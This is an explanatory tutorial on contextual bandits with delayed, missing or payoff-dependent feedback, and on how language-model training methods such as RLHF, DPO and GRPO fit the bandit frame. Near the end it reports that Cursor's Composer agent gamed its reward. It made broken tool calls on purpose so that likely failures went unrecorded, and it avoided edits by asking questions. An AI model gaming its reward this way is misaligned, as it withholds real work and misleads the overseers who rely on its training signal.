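Their method starts with all N policies. In each round it randomises in a way that keeps the estimates for all the remaining policies reasonably precise, and it drops any policy whose estimated payoff is too far below the best estimate. The margin it allows shrinks roughly as 1/√t while payoffs accumulate. With a delay, the tool uses in round t the margin it would otherwise have used in round t − d, so it follows the same learning curve d rounds later. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

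$$16\sqrt{2K\ln\frac{4T^2N}{\delta}}\,\bigl(d+\sqrt{T}\bigr).$$

For the help desk and a 5 percent chance of failure, the factor in front of the bracket is about 419. Even without a delay, the bound is then above 100,000, which is too large to be useful as a number. Its form is more useful. Without the constants and the smaller logarithmic terms, the bound is √(K ln N) × (d + √T), or about 8.3d + 2,600. The delay term is smaller than the other term until d reaches √T, about 316 rounds.

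Even the 8.3 is pessimistic. Each enquiry can lose at most 1, so the d rounds before any payoffs arrive lose at most d in total, and after that the tool learns at its usual rate. Dudik and colleagues note that when rounds are independent, a method can limit the extra loss from the delay to d. For the three-day survey that would be 3,000, or 0.03 per enquiry over the whole run. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because it has no efficient implementation and requires the exact distribution of the inputs.

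Delays vary in practice, and Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour study random delays in a problem with a fixed set of K outputs, each described by F features, where payoffs are linear in the features. They prove that if delays do not depend on payoffs, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(FT log(KT)) plus the longest average delay of any output. The best earlier bound multiplied the average delay by F<sup>3/2</sup>. With 20 features and an average delay of 3,000 rounds, the delay term falls from about 268,000 to 3,000.

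Their method works in phases and ends each phase once enough payoffs have arrived for every output it is testing, so it does not have to wait for the slowest ones. For any fraction q, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{FT\log(KT)}{q}} + (\text{rounds until a fraction } q \text{ of payoffs has arrived}).$$

If half the customers return the survey within a day and the other half never do, we can set q = 1/2. The first term then rises by a factor of √2, and the second is 1,000. So a low response rate is tolerable, as long as the customers who respond are no happier or unhappier than the rest.

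### When payoffs change while ratings are on their way

When rounds are independent, a three-day-old rating is as informative as a fresh one. If payoffs can change, the rating may be out of date when it arrives, and the delay can lower the tool's payoffs throughout the run.

In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) let an adversary choose the inputs, the payoffs and the delays. They modify EXP4, the method that weights policies by their estimated losses. If the tool has become more likely to send a reply since the original round, their version divides the late loss by the current probability instead of the logged propensity. For example, if the probability of reply 3 had risen from 0.25 to 0.4, a loss of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 instead of 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2. This deliberately underestimates some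 losses, which makes the effect of the delay easier to analyse.

With D for the sum of all the delays and η for the learning rate, the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta KT + 2\eta D.$$

The first two terms have the same form as in EXP4's bound without delay. The third arises because the tool uses old weights. Within d rounds the weights can shift by an amount proportional to ηd, and adding this up over the run gives a multiple of ηD. A lower learning rate makes old weights less harmful, but the tool then takes longer to find a good policy. The best compromise gives regret of order

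$$\sqrt{KT\ln N} + \sqrt{D\ln N}.$$

For the help desk, the first term is about 2,600. If the average delay is d rounds, then D = dT, and the two terms are equal when d = K. Since K is 10 here, an average delay of ten rounds adds as much to the bound as the missing feedback about the other replies. With an average delay of 1,000 rounds, the second term is about 26,000, and the learning rate is a tenth of what it would be without a delay.

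The table compares the delay terms in the two guarantees, with constants dropped.

| Average delay d | Independent rounds (fixed delay) | Adversarial rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 830 | 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 8,300 | 26,000 |
| 3,000 | 25,000 | 46,000 |

Levy and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on the adversarial rate by more than a constant factor. An example shows where the 26,000 comes from. Suppose payoffs change unpredictably every 1,000 enquiries and ratings take 1,000 rounds to arrive. By the time any ratings from one block arrive, the next block has begun. The tool is in effect making 100 decisions, each with a payoff of up to 1,000. Even with full feedback, competing with 1,000 policies over 100 decisions leads to regret of order √(100 × 6.9), or 26, in units of 1,000, which gives 26,000.

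The figure of 26,000 is not a forecast for an ordinary help desk, where most enquiries in one week resemble those of the week before. The danger arises when the right reply changes before the ratings arrive. If a strike changes the right reply to "Where is my parcel?" every two days, three-day-old ratings will keep misleading the tool. A faster survey would help, but more traffic would not.

The changing payoffs cause this, not the adversary's control over the delays. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour let an adversary choose the delays in the linear problem with fixed payoff distributions, and the extra regret is still only about the largest number of payoffs outstanding at once, up to a logarithm.

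A few extremely late payoffs can inflate D. If 99 percent of ratings take ten rounds to arrive and 1 percent take 50,000, the average delay is about 510 rounds and the delay term rises from 2,600 to nearly 19,000. Ignoring the slowest 1 percent brings the delay term back to 2,600 and loses at most 1,000 in payoff. Levy and colleagues credit this technique, called skipping, to earlier work on bandits without inputs. Their own method needs an upper limit on D before it starts, but they note that it can start with a guess and double it whenever the true sum turns out larger.

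### Predictions that change too quickly

Levy and colleagues also adapt SquareCB, which chooses outputs from a regression's payoff predictions. However, for any learning method, they construct a problem where the regression predicts perfectly when payoffs are immediate, but a one-round delay makes regret grow in proportion to T. This can happen because the regression's predictions may change completely from one round to the next, even if they are accurate in each round, and a learner with delayed payoffs has only an earlier version of the regression.

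They therefore require the regression to be stable, which means that the sum of the squared changes in its predictions over the run stays below a limit. They also assume that payoffs arrive in the same order as the outputs. With N = 1,000 candidate payoff models, T = 100,000 rounds and a constant delay of d rounds, the delay term in their bound is of order d√(T ln N), or 831d. This term reaches about 100,000 at a delay of 120 rounds, so the guarantee is useful for short delays at best. The bound exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √d, so a better method may exist.

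A company can test for instability by comparing today's model with the model from three days ago. If the two often predict different best replies even though customers have not changed, the model is reacting too strongly to individual ratings.

### Exploring before the results come back

Delay also affects the choice of exploration rule. In the earlier login example, LinUCB sent the little-tested reply 1 because of its uncertainty bonus, and eight more ratings would have been enough to make it switch back to reply 3.

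Suppose ratings take 3,000 rounds to arrive, a fifth of enquiries concern logins, and LinUCB updates its bonus only when it receives a rating. It will send reply 1 to about 600 login customers in a row before the first rating comes in. If reply 1 is worse by 0.2, that loses 120 in payoff. Thompson sampling, which chose reply 1 in 35 percent of cases, would send it to about 210 of them and lose 42. According to *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023), Thompson sampling copes better with delay because it keeps varying its choices between updates, whereas upper confidence bound methods change their choice only when new data arrive.

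Blanchet and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling uses each payoff when it arrives, while their version of upper confidence bounds needs a specially designed margin of uncertainty that depends on how many payoffs are missing.

Both rules also work with more complex payoff models. In *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints*, Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath (2025) use a neural network to predict payoffs and train it only on complete records, those whose payoffs have arrived. For the version with upper confidence bounds, they prove that delay adds a term to the regret bound. This term depends on the average delay and the complexity of the problem, but grows only logarithmically with T.

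### When silence may mean zero

In some settings, no signal arrives when the payoff is zero. Suppose the help desk replaces its survey with a "This solved my problem" button, and a click counts as a payoff of 1. If a customer hasn't clicked, the reply may have failed or the customer may still click later, and the record looks the same in both cases.

Advertisers have to wait for **conversions**, the purchases that follow an advertisement. Blanchet and colleagues cite a study of the advertising company Criteo in which more than 10 percent of conversions took at least two weeks, and the delays closely followed an exponential distribution. If exactly 10 percent took longer than two weeks, the average delay under that distribution would be about six days.

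Two simple ways of handling silence fail. If the tool uses only the records with a payoff, every reply appears to have a success rate of 100 percent. If it counts silence as zero, it underrates new replies. Suppose reply 1 and reply 3 each solve 60 percent of problems and clicks take six days on average. The tool has been sending reply 3 steadily for 100 days and reply 1 for three. Counting silence as zero gives reply 3 a success rate of 56 percent and reply 1 a rate of 13 percent. The tool may then stop sending reply 1 and never correct its estimate.

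A delay model separates the chance that a click will ever come from the time it takes. Let p be the probability of eventual success and m the average delay among successes. If the delay is exponential, the probability that a customer who has been silent for w days will still click is

$$\frac{p\,e^{-w/m}}{1-p+p\,e^{-w/m}}.$$

With p = 0.6 and m = 6 days, this is 48 percent after three days and 13 percent after two weeks. The tool can apply the same idea to whole groups of records. Only 21 percent of the eventual clicks on reply 1 should have arrived so far, so it divides the observed click rate of 13 percent by 0.21 and gets an estimate of about 60 percent.

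To do this, the tool needs an estimate of how long clicks take. According to Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, earlier guarantees for the case where zeros never appear assume that the learner is given the whole distribution of delays. A company can estimate that distribution from records old enough to be practically complete. Fitting p and m together on recent data is risky, because a reply that usually gets a click, but late, can produce the same few clicks in the first days as a reply that rarely gets one, but quickly.

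The delay may also differ between replies. If reply 1 contains instructions that people put off until the weekend, its clicks may take 12 days on average. After three days, the tool would then have seen a success rate of only 7 percent, and the six-day correction would raise it to 32 percent, still far below 60. A simpler method is to wait two weeks and count a reply as zero if it has received no click by then. This misses about 10 percent of the successes, which does little harm when all the replies have similar delays.

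### When bad news travels faster

A delay can depend on the payoff even when every payoff eventually arrives. Suppose 30 percent of the customers who get a certain reply are angry and rate it 0.1 within the hour, while the other 70 percent rate it 0.9, with their ratings spread evenly over the next three days. The true average is 0.66. One day after sending a batch of these replies, the tool has all the bad ratings and a third of the good ones. Their average is 0.45, so the reply looks worse than one that everyone promptly rates 0.5.

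*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) analyses this bias and gives the example of medical trials, where some side effects take longer to appear than others. Adding more customers to a young batch does not remove the bias and only increases the confidence the tool assigns to the wrong average.

The tool can use only records older than the longest possible delay. These are all complete, so their average is unbiased, but the tool learns later. It can also calculate the lowest and highest averages that the missing payoffs allow. Suppose it has sent a reply 100 times and has 60 ratings with an average of 0.7. The overall average will be 0.42 if the other 40 ratings are all 0, and 0.82 if they are all 1. If another reply is certain to average more than 0.82, the tool can drop this one without waiting, though it should also leave a margin for chance. *Contextual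 Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (Zhang, Wang and Luo, 2025) uses whichever of the two kinds of estimate gives the tighter limit.

In some problems the delay is the payoff. If the company wants to minimise the time until a customer's problem is solved, a reply that takes twice as long to work is twice as bad, and the company learns its result twice as late. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies such problems without inputs. Its examples are the time a data packet takes to cross a network, which the learner tries to minimise, and the time a visitor spends on a web page, which it tries to maximise.

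Here, a пending result already gives information about the cost. If the longest possible time is 3,000 rounds, then 1,500 rounds without a solution mean that the cost is at least half the maximum. The tool can therefore give up on bad replies before their results arrive, while the results of good replies arrive early. The extra regret is then only on the order of the best reply's average delay. If that average is 300 rounds, the extra regret is about 300 instead of 3,000.

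When a longer time means a higher reward, the rewards for the best outputs arrive last. The extra regret depends on the second-longest average delay among the outputs, so if that delay is 2,400 rounds, the tool improves little on the general limit of 3,000.

Sharing information between outputs weakens these results. In a linear model, the tool estimates each reply's loss partly from the results of other replies. Suppose the model implies that reply 8's loss equals reply 2's loss minus reply 5's. If reply 5's loss is missing and the tool counts it as zero, the lowest possible value, the estimate for reply 8 will be too high instead of too low. Zhang, Wang and Luo avoid this by testing a small set of outputs and calculating the losses of all the others from theirs. In each calculation, they use the lower limit for a loss that is added and the upper limit for one that is subtracted.

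Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour prove that some extra regret is unavoidable in linear problems where the delay is itself the quantity to minimize. This regret can be of the order of the longest delay, even if the payoff of the best output arrives immediately. When delays depend on payoffs more generally, the regret term due to delay grows with the square root of the number of features, so 20 features multiply it by about 4.5. The number of features doesn't affect that term when delays are independent of payoffs.

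### Payoffs that take months

Suppose the company wants its fixes to last, so it scores each reply by the share of the next 60 days on which the customer's login works. At 1,000 enquiries a day, the first payoff arrives after 60,000 of the 100,000 rounds, and having more customers would not shorten the 60-day wait.

The music and podcast service Spotify had this problem with new podcasts. It wanted to recommend shows that listeners would return to over two months, but a new show had no two-month record. McDonald and colleagues used the fact that the outcome becomes more predictable with each day that passes. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed the theory and reported a live test in a longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits*. The method has four steps:

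1. Collect complete 60-day histories for past shows.
2. Estimate how the early days and the final payoff vary together from show to show.
3. For a new show, use the days observed so far to calculate a probability distribution for its average final payoff.
4. Choose shows by Thompson sampling from these distributions, and update them as each day's data arrive.

The help desk could do the same with replies. Suppose that past replies average 80 percent working logins on day 10 and a 60-day payoff of 0.70. Both figures have a standard deviation of 0.1 between replies, and their correlation is 0.8. If a new reply, tried on many customers, reaches 90 percent on day 10, it is one standard deviation above average. Its predicted payoff is then 0.8 standard deviations above average, or 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.06. With a correlation of 0.2, the prediction would be only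 0.72, and its standard deviation would barely fall below 0.1. The tool keeps this uncertainty in its calculations, so it does not commit to a reply because of a lucky first week.

Zhang and colleagues show that early signals multiply the main term of their regret bound by a factor that depends on how informative the signals are about the final payoff. In this example, before any 60-day payoff arrives, the factor would be about 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. A company can estimate this factor from old data and compare several signals before running a live test.

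They tested the method in simulations based on 8.77 million listening histories. One alternative learned only from whether a listener came back on the second day. Its regret kept growing in proportion to time because an early return predicted a lasting habit poorly. Another alternative waited for the full payoff and did about as badly until day 60. The tested method, which updated its predictions every day, did almost as well as a hypothetical learner that received all 60 days of data immediately. When the researchers replaced one of the 60 available shows every day, waiting for the full payoff was no better than using the second-day signal, and daily updating had less than half the regret of either.

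The historical data were essential, because daily updating did no better than waiting when it started from an uninformative model instead of one fitted to past shows. If no past outputs have complete histories, the company might have to rely on an overseer's judgement of future effects.

Spotify then ran a two-month randomised test involving hundreds of millions of users. The existing system predicted how often a listener would return to a show, but it could not use data from the last 60 days and gave new shows a default score. The new system used the partial histories. Each time it displayed a recently released show, the display led to over 50 percent more listening in the next 60 days than under the old system. Across all shows, the number of days on which people listened rose by 7 percent per display, although slightly fewer people tried a show.

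The test provides strong evidence for the early signals but little about exploration, because both systems always ranked shows by predicted value and never explored on purpose.

An early signal works only if early and final results are related in the same way for new outputs as for old ones. Suppose someone adds a reply that switches off the login check for two weeks. All the customers who receive it can log in on day 10, so its predicted payoff is high, but many of them lose access on day 15. A tool that searches for outputs with good early signals is likely to find such exceptions if they exist. The company should keep collecting the final payoffs and compare them with the predictions, especially for replies that the tool has started choosing more often.

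### Choosing a method

| Method | When it suits | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until payoffs are complete | The delay is short compared with the run, and the outputs and inputs change slowly | Outputs go out of use, or payoffs change, before the tool has learned about them |
| Update on the payoffs that have arrived | The delay does not depend on the payoff | A reply's average rises or falls steadily as the same batch of records ages |
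| Model the delay | Silence may mean zero or late, and old records show how long payoffs take | Payoffs keep arriving after the model expected nearly all of them |
| Use an early signal | Payoffs take months, and many past outputs have complete histories | The signal improves but the final payoffs do not |

A company can check for several of these symptoms by following one week's replies over time. It estimates the average payoff of each reply after a day, a week and a month, using the same enquiries each time. The estimates should become more precise without consistently rising or falling. If they rise for most new replies, the tool has been treating slow successes as failures, and if they fall, it has been relying on early praise.

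## Language-model training described as a contextual bandit

Suppose the company replaces its ten standard replies with a language model that writes each reply. The customer's message (the prompt) is the input, the whole reply is the output, and one score for that reply is the payoff. If each customer gets a single reply, training this model is a contextual bandit problem with an enormous number of possible outputs.

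*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes training in these terms. Its "bandit environment" presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, scores it and ends the episode. The scores come from a **reward model**, a second model that predicts human judgements. OpenAI's training had three stages:

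1. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the language model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts and was ordinary supervised learning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model responded to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model supplied the payoffs.

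Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. The payoff can also come directly from a user or from a checker, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

### A penalty for drifting away

A reward model learns from a tiny sample of possible responses, so it will overrate some of the others. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a language model that fills its responses with bold type and emoji because the reward model happens to like them. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from a **reference model**, the model that came out of the first stage. The training maximises

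$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where x is a random prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** between the two models. It is 0 if they behave identically, and it becomes large if π often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write.

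The policy that maximises J multiplies each reference probability by $e^{f(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example with ten standard replies, suppose the reference policy has a 0.1 probability of sending reply 1 to the customer with the new phone. Reply 1 has a payoff of 0.9, and the other nine have a payoff of 0.2 each.

| β | Best chance of sending reply 1 | Average payoff | Penalty | Payoff minus penalty |
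|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

With β = 0.2, always sending reply 1 would earn 0.9 but incur a penalty of 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46, leaving only 0.44. The best policy therefore still sends the reference policy's other replies some of the time.

### What the penalty does to the amount of data

Zhao and colleagues prove that the penalty can greatly reduce the number of payoffs a learner needs, because the objective is curved around its maximum, so small mistakes lower it very little. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, bound the loss in each round by the average squared error of the payoff estimates, divided by β. With β = 0.2, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.0005. Without a penalty, the same error can make the learner choose the worse of two similar outputs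 and lose up to 0.02.

Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√n with n observations, so squared errors shrink as 1/n. With N candidate payoff models, the learner then needs on the order of ln N/(βε) observations to get within ε of the best policy, instead of ln N/ε². For N = 1,000, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.001, that is about 35,000 instead of 6.9 million, ignoring constants. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate when ε is small.

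Their method relies on the reference policy giving responses varied enough that a payoff model accurate on them is also roughly accurate on others. With poor coverage, the method needs extra data at the start, but that extra amount doesn't grow as the company asks for more accuracy. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimistic estimates, like those of upper confidence bounds, to limit regret to log T growth without an extra coverage assumption.

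The learner may not need to explore on purpose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that for any payoffs between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy gives every reply at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. With β = 1, a reply with a reference probability of 0.1 keeps a probability of at least about 0.037. The learner can therefore fit a payoff model, sample from the policy that would be best if the model were right, and still collect evidence about replies whose payoffs the model underestimates.

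This protection weakens quickly as β falls. Wang and colleagues' regret bound for such a learner is of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For the help desk with δ = 0.05, that is about 1,800 at β = 1 and 27 million at β = 0.2, again ignoring constants. The second figure is useless for a run of 100,000 enquiries, and Wang and colleagues find that adding an exploration bonus gives a better bound when the penalty is weak.

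All these results measure regret against the best *penalised* policy. At β = 0.2, that policy earns 0.75 from the customer with the new phone, while reply 1 earns 0.9. Over 100,000 such customers, the policy would give up 15,000 in payoff, none of which counts as regret. Leaving out this loss is reasonable if the company distrusts its reward model, but not if the payoffs measure exactly what it wants.

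The theory also fits some current training poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that the KL penalty has become less common as developers have turned to training with checkers, and that many turn it off. For bandits without inputs, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that when the penalty is weak, regret returns to the familiar √(KT) rate, ignoring logarithms.

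### Learning from comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes learning from such choices as a **dueling bandit**, in which the learner offers several outputs and learns which one wins. The standard **Bradley–Terry model** assumes that each response has a hidden score f, and that response y beats response y′ with probability

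$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))}}.$$

A reply with a score of 0.9 would beat one with a score of 0.2 about 67 percent of the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these odds, so comparisons alone can't show whether a response is good or only better than the other one. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example responses averaged 0.

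Each comparison is weak evidence. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. For example, customers may prefer a short reply to a friendly one, the friendly one to a detailed one, and the detailed one to the short one. Wu and colleagues therefore also study a general model that gives each pair of responses its own probability that one is preferred to the other. The best policy is then one that no rival can beat on average, after including the penalties for both. Their method compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy,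 and its regret still grows only logarithmically with T.

It is also possible to skip the reward model. Solving the formula for the best penalised policy for the payoff gives

$$f(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the two models' own probabilities, and a developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly. **Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) does this. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), DPO and similar methods stay entirely within the contextual bandit setting.

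DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it has the same weakness as any method that learns from an old log. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much fresh comparisons help. In their baseline, the original model wrote all the responses before training began. Their method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, and used uncertainty about the scores to help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the baseline's performance with 200,000. However, another reward model judged the comparisons in place of people, and the reported 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

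### One update from a group of four responses

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with **proximal policy optimisation** (PPO), which needs an extra network to estimate the expected payoff from each point in a response. **Group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problems, instead compares several responses to the same prompt. For example, if the model writes four answers to a maths problem and a checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO compares each score with the average of 0.25.

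1. The mean score is 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. The **advantage** of each response is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

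where $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$ and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the response more likely. The correct answer becomes more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

This formula implicitly uses inverse propensity weighting. The gradient of ln π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so the formula weights each response by 1 over the model's probability of writing it.

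Developers often take several training steps on the same batch of responses, so the model being trained comes to differ slightly from the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this using the ratio of each word's new probability to its old one, and it stops rewarding changes beyond a limit. With a limit of 20 percent and a word whose old probability was 0.30, GRPO stops rewarding increases above 0.36 if the word is in a correct answer, and decreases below 0.24 if it is in a wrong one.

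If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, only 4 percent of its groups of four contain both right and wrong answers. With 64 answers per group, 47 percent do, which is one reason developers often use large groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The only correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice the 1.73 in the group of four. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division to remove this bias, but notes that rare successes on hard problems may be what the model most needs to learn from.

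### Learning with astronomically many outputs

Language models write in **tokens**, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>940</sup> possible responses of 200 tokens. EXP4's bound of √(2KT ln N) is too large to be useful when K, the number of possible responses, is this big. The KL penalty doesn't solve this by itself, because Ji and colleagues prove that penalised regret must grow in proportion to K when the responses have nothing in common and the penalty isn't too weak.

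Responses have a lot in common. "Open the app and tap Transfer" and "Tap Transfer in the app" will earn nearly the same rating, so a rating of one helps a reward model predict the rating of the other. The bounds of Zhao and colleagues depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate payoff models instead of the number of responses, so they remain useful even when there are very many possible responses, provided one of the candidate models is correct.

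The learner also has to find good responses, which depends on the model it starts from. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the **coverage coefficient** as the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best penalised policy to its probability under the reference model. If the reference model writes a working solution once in 1,000 attempts and the best policy writes it almost every time, the coefficient is about 1,000. A learner that only samples from its current model needs roughly that many payoffs before it learns anything useful.

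A strong penalty limits the coefficient only by making the goal easier. If the only good response has a reference probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> and β is 0.05, even the best penalised policy would produce it only about once in two million attempts.

Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of payoffs a learner needs, even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues study policies described by F features and cite a method that needs on the order of F²/ε² payoffs regardless of coverage, though nobody knows how to run it efficiently. They prove that poor coverage still increases computation, because any learner that gets its responses by sampling from the models must draw at least about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to the limit set by the penalty. Their own method needs few payoffs and a manageable amount of computation if the starting model covers good responses well.

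### Whole responses or single tokens

*From r to Q* (2024) also describes the same training as a many-step problem, at the token level. The state is all the text so far, each output is one token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. A 200-token response then has a horizon of H = 200, compared with H = 1 in the response-level version.

The two versions are the same problem if nothing enters the text except the model's own tokens and a single score arrives at the end. The transitions are then deterministic and known in advance, which, as Foster and colleagues note, makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so for a response with advantage A,

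$$A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_h\mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{h-1}).$$

Giving the whole response an advantage of 1.73 is the same as giving 1.73 to each of its tokens. This is also why developers do not discount later payoffs. A discount of 1 percent per token would, for no good reason, leave the first token of a 500-token response with less than 1 percent of the credit.

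OpenAI's 2022 method already mixed the two views. Its environment was a bandit, but it charged the KL penalty token by token, and PPO's extra network gave different tokens different advantages. Such choices affect how well training works even when the underlying problem is identical:

- **Length.** Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much push per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Lambert warns that biases of this kind can make a model overthink.
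- **Ratios.** If a newer model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 2 percent higher than the old one did, the ratio for the whole response is 1.02<sup>200</sup>, or about 52. One such response could dominate an update. A method called GSPO uses the geometric mean, 1.02, instead.

Intermediate scores make the token-level view more informative. Suppose a checker marks each step of a five-step solution and finds only the last two wrong. A response-level learner receives only the fraction of correct steps, 0.6, which would be the same if the first two steps were wrong instead. A token-level learner receives a score for each step, which shows where the mistakes are. The best policy is the same in both views because the total score depends only on the prompt and the response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) makes this extra information the main argument for scoring tokens.

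Working step by step can also make good responses easier to find. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions about the payoffs, the computation required can depend on the coverage ratio for a single step instead of the ratio for the whole sequence. For a starting model that picks replies at random in the five-reply combination lock, the single-step ratio would be 10 and the whole-sequence ratio would be 100,000.

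The equivalence no longer holds when someone or something other than the model adds to the text. If the model runs a program or asks a customer a question, its next token depends on a reply that wasn't available when it received the prompt. *ArCHer* (2024) handles such conversations on two levels. At the upper level, each message is one output in a many-step problem, and a network estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go. At the lower level, the model writes a single message token by token and receives that estimate as its only payoff.

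The group-based update still works in these longer problems. The probabilities of a program's output or a customer's answer don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. A developer can therefore score four complete chats 1, 0, 0 and 0 and give every token in a chat the same advantage. Programmers call this a "bandit-style" update, but it doesn't turn the chat into a bandit problem. Credit assignment is still difficult. If the agent in one of the chats that scored 0 made nine sensible tool calls and ruined the task with the tenth, all ten get an advantage of −0.58.

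### Training on users' reactions

The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on the reactions of its own users. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. In a simplified version of the payoff, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected payoff of showing the suggestion is

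$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual payoff also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. At a steady rate, Tab would handle 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit came from making fewer suggestions that users rejected. Jain doesn't describe the test behind these figures.

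Jain's version of the gradient formula assumes that the model's behaviour doesn't affect which code it receives next. This is the bandit assumption, and it holds only approximately, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code in the next request.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes extending the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor can release an improved version about every five hours, after checking that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests. An A/B test with real users showed modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

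Composer also found two ways to avoid bad payoffs:

- Cursor had been discarding records in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail. If an honest attempt would earn −0.5 on average, leaving no record was the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never punished for code it didn't write. Left alone, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the payoff.

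Choosing a payoff is difficult even without such tricks. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began counting the characters that users accept and keep. Payoffs from users can also reward a model for influencing those users.

### Long episodes with tools

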